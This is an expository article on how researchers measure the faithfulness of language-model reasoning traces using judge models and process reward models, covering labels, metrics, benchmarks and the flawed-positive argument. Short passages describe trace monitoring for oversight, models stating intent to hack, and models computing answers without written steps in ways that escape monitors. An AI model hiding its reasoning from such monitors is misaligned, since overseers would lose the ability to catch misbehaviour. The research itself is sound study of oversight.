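# Measuring the faithfulness of AI reasoning with judge models and process reward models

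## Reasoning traces and what it means for one to be faithful

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Readers tend to take it as an explanation of that answer, but a trace is faithful only if it accurately records how the model reached its answer. Researchers cannot observe the model's actual reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, a second model checks the trace for errors. If the trace is flawed but the answer is correct, some researchers take this as a sign that the written reasoning did not produce the answer.

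Prompting was the first way to get a trace. As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a user can show a model a few worked examples, or add "Let's think step by step" to the question, and the model will write out intermediate steps and do better on mathematical and other multi-step tasks. Reasoning models, such as the early examples OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, need no such prompt. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward.

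How far a reasoning trace can be trusted depends partly on what developers reward in training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out that the prominent published training recipes mostly reward a correct final answer and do not grade the steps. Such training favours any text that helps the model reach correct answers, whether or not the text is a valid derivation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an advantage in this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If nobody grades the trace, training puts little direct pressure on it to look good, so it may contain things the final output would leave out, such as an intent to misbehave.

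### Why people read traces

Some readers want to know how a model reached its answer so they can decide whether to trust it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of people who use a model for fact-checking. Many researchers also treat the trace as a way to interpret the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 did this. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

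Other readers use traces to look for mistakes. An expert can find the step that fails in a diagnosis or proof, and a developer can debug a system. Korbak and colleagues add that traces help developers notice faults in their own tests, for instance when a model failed because the test software had a bug.

Traces also help with oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can reveal when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning text. This works in part because misbehaving models often state their intentions in their traces. Korbak and colleagues cite traces that contain phrases such as "Let's hack".

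These readers need different things from the text. A doctor checking a diagnosis can use a textbook justification even if the model reached the diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, because the doctor can judge the justification on its merits. An overseer who wants to know why an agent moved some money needs the text to reflect what happened in the model, and would be misled by a good justification that played no part in the decision.

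### Faithful, sound and plausible

A model asked to add 36 and 59 might give this working: 6 plus 9 is 15; write 5 and carry 1; 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9; the answer is 95.

The working is *sound*, meaning that its steps are true and each follows from what comes before it. Anyone who can add can check this without knowing anything about the model, because soundness does not depend on how the model produced the answer. If the first step were "6 plus 9 is 14" and the rest were unchanged, the working would be unsound, even though the answer would still be 95.

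It is also *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader. Most people learned to add this way at school and will accept it at a glance. Plausibility depends on who is reading and how carefully. A hurried reader might also accept the version with the 14, and a sound derivation that uses an unfamiliar method might persuade nobody.

The working is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached 95. There is some evidence of how one model computes this sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used tools that trace internal computation to see how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the two numbers when it writes no steps. The researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer,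 it described carrying the 1. That account is sound and plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't describe the process the model used.

Strictly, the account was an after-the-fact explanation, not a reasoning trace, because the model had already answered. If a model writes the carrying steps before answering, it may use the 5 and the 1 it has written, in which case the same words would be faithful. Faithfulness is a relation between a text and a computation, so two identical traces can differ in faithfulness. A trace can also be faithful when the reasoning is bad. A model that got 14 instead of 15, carried the error through and answered 94 could have recorded its calculation faithfully.

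The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, not as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and must lose some information, so it will always fail a strict test. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

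Definitions of faithfulness treat soundness differently. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it is "procedurally correct" and reflects the model's decision process. Wang and colleagues' survey describes work that goes further, in which human annotators label a trace unfaithful whenever the answer is right and the process is wrong. This makes a flawed trace with a correct answer unfaithful by definition. Defining soundness and faithfulness separately lets researchers test whether the two are linked.

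A correct answer does not guarantee a sound trace either. Puduppully and colleagues showed this with synthetic school mathematics problems whose structure is fully known, so a program can check every step. The program checks that the trace defines each quantity before using it, computes it from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity. The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces. On problems like those in its training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. The researchers note that none of this measures faithfulness.

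*Context faithfulness* is a separate property that shares the name. A step has it when it agrees with the documents supplied to the model. Suppose the prompt includes a stock list with 36 crates in one warehouse and 59 in another. A step that gives the figures as 36 and 59 is faithful to the context, and a step that gives 63 and 59 is not. A reader can check this by comparing the step with the list, but the comparison doesn't show how the model then added the numbers. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that many researchers confuse the two kinds of faithfulness.

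### Why nobody can read faithfulness off the page

A trace contains the words the model produced but not the computation behind them, which takes billions of operations per word. Much of that computation happens in parallel. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3, which a model may solve by recalling the result as a memorised fact, recognising it from the multiplication table and computing the division, all at once. A trace has to present steps in sequence, so it can show at most one of these routes, and it may show one that contributed little to the answer.

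Korbak and colleagues argue that when a problem is hard enough, some of the model's reasoning has to appear in its trace. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves in one direction through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it in again. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. This does not show that all of the reasoning is in the trace, or that the words carry their ordinary meaning. And when a model could solve a problem without writing anything, it writes steps only because it tends to.

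Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems, so the models learned to write working that had nothing to do with the question. None of the resulting traces was valid, but the models still answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty they had trained on. They solved nearly every problem that needed four operations or fewer, but only about 20% of those that needed fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, but they show that a model can solve short problems through hidden computation while its visible text is irrelevant.

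Models are quickly becoming able to solve harder problems without written steps. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, rating each by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The answer to any problem within that range could in principle come from computation that does not appear in the trace. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability grows as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture, so they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

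Researchers cannot yet determine whether a trace is faithful by looking inside the model, so every measure in use is a proxy. Anthropic's tools captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to interpret the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas real traces run to thousands of words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes more generally that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

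### Three kinds of proxy

The proxies fall into three families:

- Researchers can intervene, by altering the trace or the input (or, in some recent work, the model's parameters) and observing whether the answer and the trace change as they should if the trace were faithful.
- They can inspect the model's internals, and look for signs that the computation described in the trace took place.
- They can have a reader, human or machine, score the text itself.

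Proxies can disagree. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similar gap between two measures based on a model's internal features. They recorded which features were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace, and measured the overlap. Then they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Across five models, a large fall was only 8% more likely when the overlap was high.

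Scoring the text is the easiest of the three to apply, since it needs no access to the model's internals and no repeated runs, but it also faces the most obvious objection. Jacovi and Goldberg held that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People judge plausibility instead. A machine judge has the same problem because it reads the same text. Grading the trace for errors partly avoids this problem, since the grader only has to judge whether the reasoning is sound. The researcher then combines that verdict with the correctness of the answer.

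Two kinds of model do this grading. A *judge* is a language model prompted to evaluate another model's output, in this case the trace. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a trace, whereas an *outcome reward model* gives a single score to the whole solution. Both kinds of reward model come from reinforcement learning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that step-level scores give the model in training more frequent feedback than one score at the end.

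When a correct answer follows flawed reasoning, it can be unclear where the answer came from. Suppose a judge receives the altered working for 36 + 59, which has "6 plus 9 is 14" in the first line but ends with 95, and correctly flags the first line. Using 14 in the remaining steps would give 94. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later to find the perimeter, without mentioning the change. They conclude that the answer came from computation outside the written steps. That is possible, but the model might also have relied on its working throughout and miswritten a single number.

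## How judges and process reward models score a trace

Researchers' choices about labels, thresholds and prompts affect whether a judge or a process reward model (PRM) flags a line such as "6 plus 9 is 14". Some common choices hide the traces that matter here, called *flawed positives*, which reach the correct answer but contain an error.

### Splitting the trace into steps

Most researchers split a trace into steps wherever the model left a blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can fall in the middle of code or a long derivation, and that some models rarely leave one. They split only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model split the traces again so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. This altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the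 traces, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer changed.

The number of steps in a trace affects how hard it is to grade. Traces in ProcessBench average about five steps on school problems and up to nine on Olympiad problems. The 1,920 traces from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super that Wang and colleagues graded in *Reasoning Jury* averaged about 154. *Detection* only requires the grader to say whether an error exists, but *localization* requires naming the step where the first error occurs, which is much harder with 154 candidates than with five.

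### Step labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison between training on final answers and training on steps. It used GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's trace, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 traces. A PRM trained on such labels estimates whether everything so far is correct, rather than whether the current step alone is correct.

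The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the quality of the traces varied more. Among correct answers, 14.0% had an error in the trace for the best earlier system, compared with 3.4% for the best system Uesato and colleagues built. Oddly, that system used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Such models' predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the answer labels they were trained on, though the researchers warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

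In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers gave a step +1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was technically valid but ambiguous or unhelpful, and −1 if it was wrong or unreasonable. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route.

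For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first −1. After an error, it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a trace that gets x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does valid algebra with the wrong value.

By design, PRM800K contains few flawed positives. Lightman and colleagues wanted each label to be as informative as possible, so they mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong final answers that their current PRM scored highly. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct final answer. The dataset therefore gives a PRM many examples of errors in solutions with wrong answers, but few in solutions with right ones.

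### Step labels from the final answer

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without them. To label a step, they had a second model, the completer, continue the trace from that step several times until it reached an answer. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on repeated random sampling. With N continuations, the label is the share that succeed:

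soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) ÷ N

They also defined a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

Suppose the trace for 36 + 59 opens with "6 plus 9 is 14", and the completer finishes it eight times. Two completions use the 14 and end in 94, while the other six still reach the correct answer, 95. The soft label is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so both train the PRM to give a false statement a high score.

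The inventors of the Monte Carlo label defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and the label does measure that. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this is the job of a *value model*, which predicts whether a solution will end well, whereas a PRM should assess whether the current step is correct. The two assessments often agree, because errors tend to lead to wrong answers. They differ on the wrong step in a flawed positive, where the trace itself shows that the right answer can follow that step. A correct step in a hard problem can also get a Monte Carlo label of 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

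Hard labels can become less accurate as the number of continuations grows. If a completer recovers from an error 20% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 59% with four attempts and 83% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports a manual check of 160 GSM8K steps, in which hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more.

To compare sources of labels, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, labelled 860,000 traces once by Monte Carlo and once with a judge, then trained a PRM on each set. They trained a third PRM on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. On ProcessBench, which scores graders from 0 to 100 on finding the first error, the PRMs averaged 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels, 46.5 with judge labels and 56.5 with human labels. The gap was wide on the hardest problems, where the Monte Carlo PRM located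 the first error in 12.1% of erroneous traces and passed only 54.4% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels located the first error in 29.8% of erroneous traces and passed 86.3% of sound ones.

To fix this, they kept a trace only when the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the traces met this condition, and a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on the full judge-labelled set. *SCAN* (2025) describes training on a judge's labels as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. The smaller model is therefore likely to miss the errors that the judge misses.

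Other work has tried to reduce the computation needed for Monte Carlo labels. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first error by binary search. It tests a step in the middle of the trace, then moves to a later step if the continuations succeed or an earlier one if they fail. This avoids generating many continuations, but the search can miss an early error if the completer recovers from it.

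Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, object that labels based on final answers can miss wrong steps, and propose measuring *information gain* instead. They train a supervisor model to predict the correct answer Y from the trace so far, and score step j by how much it helps:

gain of step j = log p(Y | trace up to step j) − log p(Y | trace up to step j − 1)

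If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, its gain is about 0.69. If the probability stays the same or falls, the step is suspect. The method needs no step labels, but it assumes that every correct step adds information about the answer and that nothing after a wrong step does. The first assumption fails when a correct step is redundant, and the second fails in a flawed positive, where later steps still reach the right answer.

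### Training a PRM and scoring a new trace

A PRM starts out as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number, and read that number at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-predicting part and trained the model to output a label after each step. With yes-or-no labels, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled steps:

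loss = −Σ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rᵢ is the PRM's score for it, from 0 to 1. A step labelled correct adds 0.11 to the loss if the PRM scores it 0.9, and 2.30 if the PRM scores it 0.1. Training therefore moves the scores towards the labels, whatever the labels measure.

Training also biases PRMs towards the more common label. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, note that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are for correct steps, because even a failed solution usually begins well. They argue that this imbalance makes PRMs approve too many steps. Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial trace, teaching it to score the right one higher.

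Once trained, a PRM reads the whole trace in a single pass. The score for a step depends only on the problem and the text up to the end of that step, so a later correction cannot change it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5 and treats the trace as correct if no step does. If a PRM had learned to give "6 plus 9 is 14" its soft label of 0.75, this method would not flag the step as an error.

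Newer PRMs differ mainly in the source of their labels and in their output. *Generative* PRMs write a critique before each verdict, which makes them much like specially trained judges. Others learn from formal verification tools instead of human annotators, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The paper also notes that all PRMs are limited to predicting whether a step is correct and do not prove it.

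### Combining the step scores

Many uses need one score for the whole trace. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85. The usual ways of combining them give very different results:

| Rule | Score for the trace | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | flawed |
| Product | 0.22 | flawed |
| Mean | 0.75 | sound |
| Last step | 0.85 | sound |

If a trace's score is the mean of its step scores, three good steps can offset a bad one. Using the last step's score makes sense if the PRM was trained on labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which mark every step after a mistake as incorrect. Otherwise the last score mostly reflects how the trace ends, so a flawed positive can score high because it reaches the correct answer.

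The product treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is correct. It penalises long traces, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. A trace of 154 steps that each score 0.99 has a product of 0.21, slightly lower than that of the four-step trace with an obvious weak point. The minimum avoids this problem but depends on one score, so a single correct step that is wrongly scored low gives the whole trace a low score.

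Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and found little difference between scoring solutions by the product of their step scores and by the minimum. The product led to a correct answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%. But this test only required ranking solutions to the same problem. Deciding whether a particular trace is flawed requires a threshold, and the right threshold may depend on the scoring rule and the length of the trace.

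### How researchers prompt a judge

The prompt in *Reasoning Jury* is fairly typical, though longer than most. It casts the judge model as an auditor and supplies the problem, the trace with numbered steps, and the final response. The auditor must not write a fresh solution. For each weakness, it must cite the step, quote the faulty claim, explain why it is wrong and give the correct value. It must then consider whether each comment could apply to a different problem, and drop any that it rates below 4 out of 5 for specificity. Clumsy explanations of correct reasoning do not count as serious flaws. The output is a structured list that a program can read. The judge assesses only soundness, because the prompt does not ask it to check whether the model that produced the trace actually used the reasoning.

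Some researchers give the judge the whole trace at once, while others have it assess one step at a time. A judge that reads the whole trace can take later corrections into account, but the ending may affect how it assesses the middle. Assessing one step at a time removes that influence if the judge sees only the text so far, but it requires one model call per step.

A judge may or may not see the *reference answer*, which the benchmark treats as correct. Human annotators often see it. Zheng and colleagues gave theirs full reference solutions after finding that even mathematicians with doctoral-level training hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem. The *Reasoning Jury* prompt includes the model's own answer but not the reference answer. Knowing the reference answer helps a judge recognise a wrong result, but the judge can then compare answers without checking the reasoning.

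Prompts also differ in the verdict they require, which may be a yes or no, the number of the first wrong step, or a score on a rubric. The rubric in *Reasoning Jury* has four levels: neutral, minor, major and fatal. "Fatal" means that the trace contains a false rule or fact that a model trained on it might learn and reuse, whereas an arithmetic slip in one step is only "major". This rubric suits people who are selecting training data, but it does not identify *load-bearing* steps, those on which the written argument for the answer depends, because the argument may depend on a step with an arithmetic slip and not on a false general remark.

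A panel of judges can replace a single judge. In *Reasoning Jury*, several models first examine the trace separately, then either debate their findings under a moderator or pass them to one model to consolidate. Majority voting on each step caught only 38% to 63% of the erroneous steps, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same ones. Treating a step as erroneous if any judge flagged it did nearly as well as debate, and did better on two of the six panels. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several independent readings. Three runs of the same model also improved greatly on one run, so the readings did not need to come from different models.

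### What the metrics measure

To test a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Suppose experts label 20 traces as flawed and 80 as sound, and a judge flags 15 of the flawed traces and 8 of the sound ones.

- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.
- *Specificity* is the share of sound traces that it passes: 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. The 8 sound traces that it flagged are *false alarms*.
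- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.825. A judge that passed everything would get 0.50. Its plain accuracy would be a flattering 0.80, because most of the traces are sound.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right (15 ÷ 23 = 0.65). The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b), which stays close to the lower of the two. Here F1 is 0.70.
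- *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The judge and the experts agree on 87 traces. Two graders who flagged 23% and 20% of traces at random would agree on about 66, so kappa is about 0.62.
- *Exact localization* is the share of flawed traces in which the judge names the right first error. If it does so in 9 of the 20, the figure is 0.45.

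This judge's F1 can be 0.60, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on the definition. ProcessBench uses the harmonic mean of exact localization on erroneous traces and specificity on sound ones, which would give 0.60. The "Balanced F1" in *Reasoning Jury* is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which would give 0.82, although the paper computes it over steps rather than traces.

The proportion of flawed traces also affects how often a judge's flags are correct. If only 50 traces in 1,000 were flawed, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 38 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

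Papers on PRMs often report *best-of-N* accuracy, which is how often the solution that a PRM ranks highest among N has the correct answer. It is a poor measure of error detection, because a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning counts as a success. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the Monte Carlo PRM did slightly better on best-of-8 than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), although it was far worse at finding errors. Neither beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which got 66.2%.

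### ProcessBench, PRMBench and current scores

ProcessBench has 3,400 traces, written by twelve open models, on problems from grade school to Olympiad level. For each trace, the grader must name the first erroneous step or state that there is none. At least three experts labelled every trace, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the traces because no three experts agreed. On the hardest subset, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the erroneous traces that survived. The benchmark therefore over-represents errors that experts can agree on, and real traces are probably harder to grade.

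A good score on ProcessBench does not guarantee that a grader can catch flawed positives, which are traces that reach the right final answer despite an error in the reasoning. Of the benchmark's 2,221 erroneous traces, 1,700 have wrong final answers and 521 are flawed positives. A grader that missed all 521 but did perfectly on everything else would still average about 89.

When the benchmark appeared, Zheng and colleagues found that the available PRMs did worse than both general models prompted as judges and a PRM simply trained on PRM800K. PRMs have since improved. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, still had the best overall result in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026). Agrawal and colleagues reported that its 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of about 82 on GSM8K, 77 on MATH, and 66 to 67 on the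 two Olympiad-level subsets.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests a wider range of abilities, and scores every step. Its *soundness* category covers different types of error, *sensitivity* (in a different sense from the metric) covers missed conditions and misleading details, and *simplicity* covers redundant steps. Its overall PRMScore averages one F1 for correct steps and one for faulty steps. A redundant step can be perfectly true, so a low PRMScore may partly reflect tolerance of padding. These are results that Agrawal and colleagues reported in June 2026, in percent, with balanced accuracy worked out from their figures:

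| Grader | Faulty steps caught | Good steps passed | Balanced accuracy | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.7 | 95.4 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| PRISM (the same PRM, retrained) | 52.9 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 50.9 | 83.3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 73.9 | 52.3 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o (general model as judge) | 58.2 | 82.9 | 70.6 | 66.8 |

The standard Qwen model misses more than two thirds of the faulty steps, though this is not obvious from its PRMScore. GenPRM has almost the same balanced accuracy but errs in the opposite direction, rejecting nearly half of the good steps. The two PRMs could therefore give very different counts of flawed positives in the same traces.

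Stronger judges do considerably better. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues left out ProcessBench because its traces are short by current standards. They relied mainly on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with human labels on every step. On Hard2Verify, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a Balanced F1 of 83.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.7. Three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after debate, at less than a sixth of the cost of Opus. The Hard2Verify paper also tested PRMs, and the best scored between 35 and 60. On DeltaBench, which adds coding, science and general reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored only 61.8, so results from competition mathematics may overstate how well judges do elsewhere.

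## The case that a correct answer from flawed reasoning shows unfaithfulness

Suppose a judge or PRM flags a step in a trace that ends in the correct answer, and the step really is wrong. Some researchers conclude that the trace is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues illustrate such a case with a question about prime numbers: is the product of the two smallest primes greater than their sum? The trace in their example goes like this:

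1. The two smallest primes are 2 and 3.
2. Their product is 2 × 3 = 6.
3. Their sum is 2 + 3 = 23.
4. 6 is greater than 5, so yes.

The answer "yes" is correct. But if the sum were 23, as in step 3, step 4 should compare 6 with 23 and the answer should be no. Step 4 instead uses 5, which does not appear in the first three steps.

### The argument

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes most of its tests for unfaithfulness as proofs by contradiction, and the argument from flawed positives has the same form. If the trace is faithful, the model reached its answer by the written steps. One of those steps is wrong and the rest of the written argument depends on it, so the model should have reached a wrong answer. It reached the right one, so the trace is unfaithful, and something other than the written steps produced the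 answer.

Barez and colleagues argue that anyone who followed the written steps literally would reach a different answer, so the model must have used computation that it did not write down. More generally, they require a justification to be causally relevant to its conclusion. A statement fails this requirement if it could be swapped for its negation without changing the answer. A flawed positive is close to a natural version of that test, since a false statement stands where a true one should be and the answer is the same as if the statement were true. They also require a justification to be complete, meaning that it discloses everything that mattered to the conclusion. The trace about primes fails both requirements, because the 23 has no effect on the answer and nothing explains the 5.

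The argument also has a practical advantage, because flawed positives can be studied without editing the trace. Other researchers test whether a model depends on its trace by inserting errors into it, but the model may not treat edited text as it would treat its own. Arcuschin and colleagues emphasise that the models in their study wrote every trace themselves, with no misleading hints in the prompt.

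The argument shows only that the flawed step, as written, did not produce the answer. The other steps may have mattered. In the example, the model could have gone back to the 2 and the 3 in step 1 and added them again. The trace would then be an accurate record of what the model did, except for step 3.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

A proof by contradiction leaves no room for luck, but a wrong step sometimes leads to a right answer by chance, for instance when a second error cancels it. The argument is more defensible as a claim about probability. It then depends on how much likelier a flawed positive is if the model computed its answer apart from the text than if it computed the answer through the text:

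likelihood ratio = P(flawed positive | apart from the text) ÷ P(flawed positive | through the text)

Multiplying the prior odds that the model worked apart from the text by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the flawed positive.

Suppose a model computed its answers apart from the written reasoning in 1,000 traces and through it in another 1,000, and that 100 traces in each group contain an error in a step that the written argument depends on. In the first group, the error doesn't affect the answer, so if the model is usually right on such problems, perhaps 80 of the 100 flawed traces still end in the correct answer. In the second group, the error spoils nearly all the answers, and perhaps 5 are still correct by luck. Flawed traces with correct answers are therefore 16 times as common in the first group (80 ÷ 5). Someone who initially thought that one trace in five was of the first kind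 (odds of 1 to 4) should, on seeing such a trace, put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the kind of question. A flawed calculation will rarely produce the right number, but a flawed argument may get a yes-or-no question right half the time, so 50 of the 100 traces would still reach the correct answer instead of 5. The ratio drops to 1.6, and the same person should raise their estimate only from 20% to 29%. The example about primes is a yes-or-no question, so its correct answer is weak evidence on its own. The unexplained 5 is much stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to have written the right sum by luck.

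Two considerations favour the argument. First, models increasingly solve hard problems with no written working, so hidden computation is a more plausible explanation for a correct answer after a flawed trace. Second, training that rewards only correct answers discourages errors in text the model relies on, but not in text it ignores. Errors should then be more common in traces the model did not use, which would push the ratio above 16.

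### Definitions that build in the inference

Some researchers define "unfaithful" to include correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. In *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024) present a method in which a language model translates a logic problem into formal symbols, plans a solution, derives the answer and then checks its work. To compare the method with others, they sorted answers into faithful, unfaithful and false. They call a correct answer faithful if it comes from valid and reasonable logic, and unfaithful otherwise. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, people sorted the answers by hand and put every wrong answer in the "false" group.

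One of their problems concerns a golf tournament. Six players tied, one of the six was from Belgium, and a Belgian player called Descampe was on the leaderboard. These premises don't establish whether Descampe was in the tie, because the tied Belgian could have been someone else. An ordinary chain of thought concluded that Descampe was in the tie, so its answer was wrong. If the model had reasoned the same way but answered "uncertain", the answer would have been correct and the case would have been unfaithful.

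Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, use a rule based on agreement between trace and answer. They treat a trace as unfaithful if an incorrect trace leads to a correct answer or a correct trace leads to a wrong one. The two definitions agree when the answer is right and differ when it is wrong:

| Trace | Answer | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
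| correct | correct | faithful | faithful |
| incorrect | correct | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| correct | wrong | false | unfaithful |
| incorrect | wrong | false | faithful |

The last row shows an advantage of Li and colleagues' rule. A trace that accurately records a mistaken calculation, such as the sum that ended in 94, counts as faithful. But the rule would also count a trace as faithful if it contained one error and the answer was wrong for an unrelated reason.

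Li and colleagues checked by hand 50 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each of six datasets. Nearly all the mismatches between trace and answer were incorrect traces with correct answers, and most came from two sets of logic problems, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. On ProntoQA, 17 of the 44 correct answers followed an incorrect trace, compared with 7 of 21 on ProofWriter and only 1 of 42 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The answer format probably explains part of this gap. ProntoQA answers are either true or false, so a flawed argument has a good chance of ending in the right one, whereas GSM8K answers are numbers.

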